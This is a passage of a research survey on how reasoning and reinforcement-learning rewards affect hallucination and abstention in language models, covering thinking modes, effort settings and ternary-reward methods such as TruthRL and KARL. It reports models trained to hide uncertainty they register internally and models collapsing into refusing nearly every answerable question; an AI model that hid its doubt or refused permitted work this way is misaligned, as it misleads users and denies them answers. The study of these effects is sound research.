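| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The repair worked well for three of the four models. The smallest needed 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to refuse reliably. But raising the share to 50% lowered the average math accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from about 55% to 45%.

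The data don't fully support Shi and colleagues' view that the improvement on factual questions shows the models had learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. All the answerable questions in their tests were math, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well. On solvable problems, "I don't know" also received the same zero reward as a wrong answer, so the training taught models to recognize defective questions, which is a different skill from recognizing that they don't know a fact, such as someone's birthday. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the problems labeled unanswerable and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

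Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model sees before the user's question) listing the situations in which the model should not give a definite answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without refusing many more answerable questions. The models could therefore abstain more than they did by default, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness.

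### The same model with thinking on and off

The best evidence that reasoning reduces hallucination comes from models that can answer with or without thinking, because the parameters are identical and the model therefore has the same stored knowledge in both modes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared six such models on 800 SimpleQA questions, without search. The table gives each result without thinking and then with a modest amount. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

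| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error share (%) | Abstentions (%) | Errors over attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
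| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |

Thinking reduced the error share in four of the six models. GPT-5 answered more questions, got twice as many right and made fewer errors, which is a gain in usable knowledge. The Qwen models recalled nothing extra but declined more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted more questions instead, but their answers were about as unreliable as before. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure, but omitted this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of questions when given it.

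Thinking helps models answer questions like this even though there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was correct. Thinking raised this rate for every model on both question sets, in some cases nearly doubling it. The gain was no larger on questions labeled as needing several steps, so breaking a problem into parts does not explain it.

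They found two causes by replacing the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Flash with other text:

- **Extra computation.** They swapped the chain for the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. Longer filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and then began to hurt.
- **Related facts.** They extracted the facts mentioned in the chain, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. This recovered much of the benefit. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it answered directly and the right one after listing the earlier kings.

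Thinking therefore helps a model reach facts that it has stored but cannot recall immediately. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that thinking recovers 40–65% of such facts in models trained to think, but only 5–15% of facts the model has not stored. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they could on recall questions, and that training with checkable answers can improve this. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports better recall of facts that were common in the training data but that the model had previously failed to produce. So the same kind of training that makes a model less likely to abstain can also remove errors by improving recall.

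None of these results shows a model checking its answers, which is the more familiar argument for reasoning. The clearest evidence for checking comes from another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who sampled each model up to 15 times and took the most common answer. Errors fell for all five models, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for a distilled DeepSeek model. Most of the avoided errors became abstentions, though on SimpleQA 26% became correct answers for GPT-5 mini and 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparing several attempts catches errors, as it did in the *Nature* experiment, but a single long chain of thought may not include such a comparison.

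### More thinking at higher effort settings

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more thinking helps further in 14 reasoning models, using SimpleQA, the Parametric part of FACTS, and FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts (such as "Which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died?"). Beyond the lowest thinking settings, accuracy barely changed for most models, and errors often increased. On SimpleQA, the error share rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For GPT-5, this increase nearly cancelled the drop in errors from switching thinking on, although its accuracy stayed about twice as high as without thinking.

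There were exceptions. Grok-3 mini's error rate was 2 to 8 points lower at high effort, depending on the test, and one distilled DeepSeek model improved by more than 12 points on SimpleQA.

Zhao and colleagues then looked at the questions on which a model's behavior changed. Of the new SimpleQA errors that gpt-oss-20b made at high effort, 95% were on questions it had declined at low effort. Of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided, 93% became abstentions. In both cases, longer thinking mainly changed how willing the model was to answer.

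Newer models show a similar split on AA-Omniscience. In the table below, the accuracy and hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra are secondhand readings from November 2026. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% at medium effort, which matches the secondhand reading. The accuracy and net scores for Claude Fable 5.2 are rounded figures from Artificial Analysis, and the remaining numbers are calculated.

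| Model and effort | Accuracy (%) | Omniscience hallucination rate (%) | Error share (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 48.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58.3 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 53.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 61.1 | 42.5 | 16.5 | 44.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 61.6 | 49.8 | 19.1 | 42.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77 | about 57 | 13 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 78 | about 59 | 13 | 65 |
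| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | about 57 | 12 | 67 |

Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra each made about 2.6 more errors per 100 questions at the higher setting. Gemini also answered more than nine more questions per 100 correctly, while GPT-6 Astra's correct answers rose by only 0.5 per 100. Gemini's net score improved by almost seven points even though its hallucination rate nearly tripled. Accuracy and hallucination do not have to rise together, since Claude Fable 5.2 became slightly more accurate without making more errors.

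Other tests from 2026 found that reasoning effort had little effect. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with a reference model of a simulated world. On its grid-world test, GPT-5.5 had an overall hallucination rate between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting, including with reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at maximum effort, mostly because its rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. In *PhantomBench*, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when s1.1 thought longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, while its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or declined. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

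An effort setting changes more than the length of the reasoning chain. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens it finished, and sometimes answered wrongly. Some of its apparent caution at low effort was therefore due to interrupted reasoning. At the other extreme, gpt-oss-20b often exceeded the maximum length in *PhantomBench*. For some open models, Zhao and colleagues lengthened the chain by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which may itself lead the model to revise its answer. Nobody outside the companies knows whether developers also train their models to answer more readily at some settings than at others.

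There is a simple theoretical reason for accuracy to level off. A model that thinks without search is only reprocessing its own parameters, so it cannot end up with more information about the answer than they contain. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a bound. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the parameters hold *I* units of information about the right one, then

probability of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2)/log *m*

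For a birthday the model has never seen, *I* = 0 and *m* = 365, so the bound is about 88%, however long the model thinks. A blind guess would actually be wrong 99.7% of the time. The bound covers both abstentions and errors, so it can't be used to predict which the model will produce.

More thinking helps when the model can search for information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions designed to require difficult research. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the error share from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the error share by more than 10 percentage points.

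### Why reasoning changes hallucination

Researchers have proposed three main ways in which reasoning could increase hallucination: binary rewards train the model not to abstain, a long chain of thought leads it to answer when it would otherwise abstain, or false statements early in the chain lead to more false ones later. Only the first requires a change in the model's parameters, so it cannot by itself explain why one fixed model makes more errors at higher reasoning effort.

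The effect of binary rewards is clear in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that one of eight responses is correct, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is 1/8, so training reinforces the correct response and discourages the abstentions as strongly as the errors. If none of the eight is correct, every response scores zero and nothing changes. A binary reward therefore directly discourages abstention only on questions the model can sometimes answer. It can reduce abstention on questions the model cannot answer only if the habit generalizes to them.

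Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide evidence that habits carry over. They trained two small models to judge whether programs contained bugs, giving one fixed reward for answering "correct" and a different one for answering "buggy" with an input that made the program fail. When the reward for finding bugs was too high, the models began to call about half of the correct programs buggy, although that answer never earned a reward on a correct program.

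They also varied the reward for "I don't know" on grade-school math, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got about 70% of its answers right. In theory, the model should switch from answering to abstaining when the reward for abstaining reaches about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. The model kept answering in every run with a reward below that level, and a large enough reward made it abstain on at least four problems in five. Because the starting model and the problems were the same across runs, the experiment shows that the reward can cause the change in willingness to answer. The change can also be crude, since this model went from answering most problems to answering few, whereas a good test-taker following the threshold rule would abstain only on the problems it was likely to get wrong.

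The distilled models in *AbstentionBench* abstained less even though they had no reinforcement learning, so rewards are not the only cause of overconfidence. Imitating a teacher that nearly always reaches a definite answer may be enough to cause it.

There is also evidence that training suppresses the expression of doubt without destroying the information behind it. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the chain of thought in their grading, they found more signs of uncertainty there than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the truth from the internal activity of a model that had stopped reporting it. Yao and colleagues conclude instead that incomplete reasoning training partly erases a model's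 internal record of its uncertainty. But nine of the ten figures in their results table for this experiment are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, so the table is probably a mistake.

The second explanation, that long chains lead a model to commit to an answer, fits the finding that errors at higher effort come mostly from questions the model had previously declined. In one chain from gpt-oss-20b, "maybe in 2005" became "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after the model invented supporting details. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. They also report that wrong answers first appear 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker support than it seems, because the chains were more than eight times longer at high effort, so the wrong answer appeared after more words. Longer thinking also made Grok-3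 mini abstain more, so a long chain can also lead a model not to answer.

If errors compound during reasoning, they should turn some correct answers into wrong ones. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) identifies questions that a model answers correctly without thinking and incorrectly with it. But such reversals can explain at most 5% of the new SimpleQA errors that gpt-oss-20b made at high effort, because the other 95% replaced abstentions.

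Gekhman and colleagues measured compounding more directly by using search to check every fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning chains. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of chains with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. The gap shrank when they compared chains for the same question, but the fitted line still implied roughly 16% fewer correct answers after a false fact. They did not test the effect of inserting false facts, so the false facts may partly be a symptom of a bad attempt rather than its cause. Still, keeping only chains whose facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, which gives developers a reason to try rewarding factual accuracy at each step.

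## Training experiments that reward abstention

A ternary reward scores a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error, so unlike a binary reward, it encourages a model to say "I don't know". Since 2025 several groups have used ternary rewards to train open models. Errors often fell by more than half, but some models stopped answering altogether, and most gave fewer correct answers.

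### Earlier methods: examples and preferences

Before that, researchers mostly taught refusal by example. The best-known method is *R-Tuning* (2024), which finds training questions that the model cannot answer, changes their answers to "I don't know", and trains the model on the edited set. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the model on preferences among several possible answers to each question, so that it learned when to pick "I don't know".

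These methods determine before training starts which questions the model should decline. Later tests suggest that models learned to refuse largely regardless of what they knew. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a version of R-Tuning by sampling 256 answers to each training question and training the model to decline the questions on which all 256 were wrong. After this training on factual questions, the model declined 91% of grade-school math problems, and the share it solved fell from 83% to 2%. Similarly, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that R-Tuning cut a Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 82% to 10%.

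Training on preferences has a similar weakness if the data stay fixed while the model changes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. In tests by Wei and colleagues, DPO on a fixed set of preferences raised a Llama model's average net score only from −16 to −10. Collecting new preferences from the updated model after each round raised the score to 13 over three rounds, but it fell to −2 in the fourth. Reinforcement learning, which collects new responses at every step, achieved a score of 26 with a ternary reward.

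### How a ternary reward works in GRPO

Most of these experiments use GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same question. It calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

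Suppose a group of four has one correct response, one abstention and two errors.

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.51 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

With the binary reward, training discourages the abstention exactly as much as the errors. (Scoring errors 0 instead of −1 would give the same advantages, since subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.) With the ternary reward, the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the abstention has an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.30 and becomes slightly more likely.

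The sign of an abstention's advantage depends on the other responses in the group. With two correct responses, one abstention and one error, the abstention's advantage would be −0.30. This reward encourages abstention when errors outnumber correct answers and discourages it when they don't, which is the threshold rule at 50%. Wei and colleagues describe abstention as discouraged in any group with a correct response, but the table contains a counterexample.

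### What TruthRL found

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a collection of factual questions with documents that may help answer them. They tested the models on CRAG and on three datasets not used in training. Natural Questions contains real search queries, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require combining several facts. The models answered with and without retrieved documents, and a larger Llama model graded the responses.

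The table gives averages over the four tests. Each cell shows the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and errors, in that order. The abstentions are calculated from the other two figures, and rounding makes some cells add up to 101. RLKF is an earlier method that trains on preferences derived from how consistently the model answers.

| Training | Llama, from memory | Llama, with documents | Qwen, from memory | Qwen, with documents |
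|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 / 15 / 53 | 38 / 8 / 54 | 23 / 16 / 61 | 39 / 15 / 47 |
| Worked examples with correct answers | 25 / 0 / 75 | 41 / 0 / 59 | 21 / 0 / 79 | 41 / 0 / 59 |
| R-Tuning | 20 / 47 / 34 | 40 / 11 / 49 | 10 / 79 / 11 | 38 / 27 / 36 |
| RLKF | 25 / 40 / 35 | 37 / 28 / 35 | 17 / 44 / 39 | 31 / 50 / 19 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37 / 0 / 63 | 52 / 0 / 48 | 29 / 1 / 71 | 48 / 2 / 50 |
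| GRPO, ternary reward (TruthRL) | 31 / 49 / 21 | 44 / 37 / 19 | 19 / 69 / 13 | 38 / 48 / 15 |

TruthRL had the highest net score in every column and the fewest errors in all but one. In its best-known result, for Llama on CRAG with documents, the error share fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%, and accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

Comparison with the untrained model hides the correct answers lost to abstention, because training with either reward also teaches a model to find answers in documents and to recall facts. The difference between the last two rows shows the effect of the ternary reward, which was 6 to 10 fewer correct answers and 29 to 58 fewer errors per 100 questions.

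TruthRL seems to have mostly declined the right questions. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with a binary reward was wrong nearly every time. On questions that name the candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", errors fell from 40% to 17%. Abstentions on these questions rose by only four points, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers.

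### The size of the reward

If a correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and an abstention *r*, a model that is right with probability *c* scores 2*c* − 1 on average when it answers. It should answer when *c* is above (1 + *r*)/2, so raising *r* from −0.5 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 25% to 75%.

Wei and colleagues tested three values of the abstention reward on CRAG. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 per 100 questions and correct answers by about one. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced errors by only another 3.6 and correct answers by about six.

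In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The cells again show the percentages of questions answered correctly, abstained on and answered wrongly.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
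|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 0 / 51 | 61 / 0 / 39 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 7 / 46 | 60 / 7 / 33 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 78 / 6 | 56 / 16 / 27 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48 / 41 / 10 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way, but the trend is much larger than that. The first row matches theory, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and abstaining can never earn a higher expected reward. The last row shows that a reward that works for one model can fail for another. Qwen kept most of its correct answers and lost most of its errors, while Granite, which had been right on just under half the questions, stopped answering.

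Granite had the opposite problem on competition math, where it writes its own answers. The untrained model abstained on only 0.03% of problems, and because reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses that the model produces, the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning: they trained the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know", so that it would produce some abstentions. After reinforcement learning, that model got 35% right and 26% wrong. They present this as halving the untrained model's errors for a loss of ten points of accuracy. Reinforcement learning without the extra step gave 66% right and 34% wrong, so the model with the extra step gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems. The two runs used different abstention rewards, so the extra step may not explain the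 whole gap.

The other option is to keep the reward for abstaining at zero and vary the penalty *L* for an error. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model gave wrong answers about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

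The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. After 80 training steps, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only 10% of them and still declined more than 95% of the hard ones. So a model that refuses nearly everything early in training may recover.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Some models do not recover. One reason is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group has three errors and one abstention, the ternary rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the abstention's advantage is 1.73, as large as that of the only correct answer under the binary reward. Lowering the abstention reward to −0.99 changes nothing, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, give the general formula. If a group contains only two different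 rewards, and a share ρ of its responses received the higher one, then

advantage of the higher reward = √((1 − ρ)/ρ), and of the lower reward = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

When a group contains only errors and abstentions, GRPO's normalized advantages do not depend on the size of the rewards. GRPO therefore pushes toward abstention just as strongly when abstaining earns slightly more than an error as when it earns much more.

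Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". They trained the same Llama and Qwen models as TruthRL, but on Natural Questions, and sorted the groups of responses by content. Early in training, the most common of the groups that affect abstention contained only errors and abstentions. The models therefore learned to abstain before they learned to find answers they could have found. In the worst runs, which used a batch size of 64, the model soon declined every question. Every response then earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning.

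On Natural Questions, the Llama model trained with the ternary reward answered 35% of questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, compared with 56% and 44% under the binary reward. After training, Qwen declined 83% of the questions and answered 12% correctly, about half its accuracy before training.

Normalization is not the only cause. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, showed that a model can collapse without it. Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the starting model, which ought to stop a model that used to answer from refusing everything. Let *p* be the probability that the model attempts an answer, and *v* the internal score that sets it, so that a very negative *v* means *p* is near zero. For one question, the training pressure on *v* is

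*p*(1 − *p*) × [*c* − (1 − *c*)*L* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

The first two terms in the bracket are the expected reward from answering. The last term comes from the KL penalty, where β is the penalty's strength and *v*₀ is the starting score. Because *p*(1 − *p*) multiplies the whole bracket, both the reward and the KL penalty have less effect as *p* approaches zero.

A model that could set *v* separately for every question would still do well, answering where *c* is high and abstaining where it is low. But real models use the same parameters for all questions, so if the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them loses points on average, the hard ones lower *v* for the easy ones too. Eventually, almost no training pressure remains to raise *v* again for the easy questions. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative toward zero, so a developer watching it would think training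 was going well.

Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had to begin each response by choosing between answering and refusing. On 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and did not start again for about 6,000 more.

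These runs are somewhat artificial, because Che and colleagues chose training questions that met their conditions and let the model refuse only at the first word. Still, the main condition, that answering everything loses points, is easy to meet. By their count, at least 33 of the models in the original AA-Omniscience test met it at a penalty of 1. The best models of late 2026 have net scores clearly above zero on that test, so meeting the condition with them would take harder questions or a larger penalty.

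TruthRL used a penalty of 1 and did not collapse. Che and colleagues attribute this to its training questions, which came with documents that made them easier to answer. TruthRL did collapse in one variant, where Wei and colleagues graded answers by simple text matching instead of using a language model. The trained model declined 96% of the questions and got none right. Text matching marks many correct answers wrong, so the model was often penalized for correct answers and learned to decline.

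### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Most fixes make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. Wei and colleagues, for example, rewarded abstention only on questions that the untrained model had failed 256 times. This lowered the average net score slightly, from 26 to 23, perhaps because the list of questions went out of date as the model improved.

KARL instead estimates the model's knowledge during training, using the group of responses that GRPO already samples. If any response in the group is correct, correct responses get a reward of 1, and errors and abstentions get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get 1 and errors get −1. When used from the start, this rule still produced a cautious model, with 36% correct answers and 50% abstentions on Natural Questions. Gao and colleagues therefore added a first stage in which half the data has a binary reward, under which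 groups without a correct answer have no effect. The full method gave 43% correct answers, 41% abstentions and 17% errors. When the first stage used the binary reward for all the data, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate what a model knows. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 800,000 obscure facts and found that a single sampled answer identified unknown ones with a precision of 91–97%. Separating facts that a model knows well from those it knows weakly took at least four samples. KARL does not make that distinction. It counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly once in a group, so training discourages abstention on that question even if most of the other answers were wrong. This helps explain why KARL leaves more errors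 than the plain ternary reward. Even so, its net score is higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and test that Gao and colleagues report.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantages rather than the rewards, because changing the reward for abstention shifts the group's average and so also changes the advantage of the correct answers. It first computes ordinary ternary advantages, then adds 1 − 2*a* to the advantage of each abstention, where *a* is the share of attempted answers that were correct. In the example group of four, *a* is 1/3, so the abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

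The evidence that TIAR improves on the plain ternary reward is weak. It scored higher on 17 of 31 AbstentionBench datasets, using a measure that combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. That is about what chance would give, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once. They claim that TIAR leads in five of six categories, but they count a category if it wins or ties on either of two models. TIAR also adds a full point to abstentions in groups with no correct answer, which strengthens the pressure that Gao and colleagues blame for collapse. The runs lasted only 20 steps, perhaps too few for that pressure to have an effect.

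Search agents, models that look things up over several steps before answering, show both the problem and a repair. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. When they added a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining, a model that had not first studied example searches declined 99.9% of the questions. By the threshold rule, it should have declined only those it had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. A model that had first studied 5,000 examples of successful searches did not decline almost everything, but its accuracy fell steadily as the fixed reward rose.

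The AWA-RL method first measures the agent's success rate, *s*, on each training question. The reward for declining to answer is then 1 − *s*^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, this reward is 0.45 on a question the agent gets right 5% of the time and 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time. At that setting, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when *s* is above about 25%. The algorithm also lowers the reward for declining whenever the agent declines more often than the measured success rates imply.

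| Reward for declining (agent trained on examples first) | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

AWA-RL kept about four more correct answers per 100 questions than the fixed reward did, with almost the same error share. It also trained from scratch without collapsing, reaching 46% correct and 30% wrong answers.

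### A threshold set by the user

A fixed reward trains a model to one level of caution, which will not suit every user. Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is not always enough to make it abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but the models still typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions on tests of math, medicine and science.

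Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a 4-billion-parameter model to follow such instructions. Each training question stated a random threshold *t*, and the scoring deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The model learned to abstain but did not adjust to the threshold, and it abstained too often even at *t* = 0, where abstaining is pointless. The researchers concluded that so many different thresholds made the training signal too noisy. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on varying penalties, and it responded only weakly to them.

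He and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the formula for groups with only two distinct rewards. The threshold affects training only through the size of the penalty, and GRPO cancels out that size in any group that lacks one of the three outcomes, as nearly all groups do. Che and colleagues derived a related result for a model that mostly abstains. If one response in a group of *G* attempts an answer and the rest abstain, the attempt has an advantage of √(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong. The model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even with a penalty of 4.5, which should make it answer only above 82%.

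Skipping the division by the standard deviation fixes this, but the penalty is then 9 points at *t* = 0.9 and 99 points at *t* = 0.99, so questions with high thresholds can outweigh the rest. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − *t*)^*b* and raise *b* from 0 to 1 during training, which shrinks the largest penalties without moving the threshold. Their 4-billion-parameter model did follow the instructions. Averaged over eight tests, raising *t* from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of attempted answers from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model again failed to adjust to the threshold.

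An accuracy of 81% is still short of the 90% requested, and the average hides large differences between subjects.

### Transfer to new subjects and larger models

Learned abstention transfers fairly well between sets of factual questions. TruthRL trained only on CRAG, and errors fell on all three other sets. KARL trained on Natural Questions, and its Llama model made 34 fewer errors per 100 biomedical questions while answering slightly more of them correctly. Mohamadi and colleagues report that models trained on one set of medical questions kept the same trade-off on another.

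Transfer to reasoning problems is less predictable. TruthRL slightly improved a model's accuracy on grade-school math. But when Gao and colleagues tested the plain ternary reward on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama's accuracy fell from 64% to 53% as the model declined to answer 28% of the problems. KARL reduced accuracy by only about two points.

He and colleagues' results are more worrying for anyone who mainly cares about recall. Their training data were half math and half HotpotQA. On math, the 30-billion-parameter model met the requested accuracy almost exactly. On SimpleQA Verified, its answers fell short of the requested accuracy by 37 points on average, no better than those of a model trained with a binary reward. It declined many more questions than that model, but the answers it gave were hardly more likely to be right. On AA-Omniscience, the average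 shortfall shrank from 27 points to 21. He and colleagues point out that errors on such tests often come from missing facts, which leaves the model fewer questions to sort into known and unknown.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to abstain with keeping the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which answers to release. On Qwen3-14B, none of their changes to the reinforcement learning gave consistent gains, though each run used only 504 questions. On TriviaQA, the selector released answers to 31% of questions and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% and 23.0% for a simple confidence filter. On a second set of questions, the selector scored worse than declining every question.

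The evidence on model size comes from models far smaller than the largest commercial ones. On CRAG, TruthRL reduced errors by 24 per 100 questions for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 9 for models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which made fewer errors before training. Across all four tests, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 51%, while its error rate fell from 29% to 21%. GPT-5 got 65% right and 28% wrong on the same tests. The trained model was thus more cautious than GPT-5, but training did not give it the knowledge it lacked.

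### The cost in correct answers

The table compares several experiments with similar training that gave no credit for abstaining. The differences are per 100 questions.

| Source | Training and test | Correct answers lost | Errors avoided | Errors avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | TruthRL, Llama 8B, four tests from memory | 5.7 | 42.8 | 7.5 |
| Wei and colleagues | TruthRL, Llama 8B, four tests with documents | 7.8 | 28.9 | 3.7 |
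| Gao and colleagues | Plain ternary reward, Llama 8B, Natural Questions | 21.4 | 32.2 | 1.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | KARL, Llama 8B, Natural Questions | 13.6 | 27.0 | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | AWA-RL, Qwen 7B, three tests with search | 2.3 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
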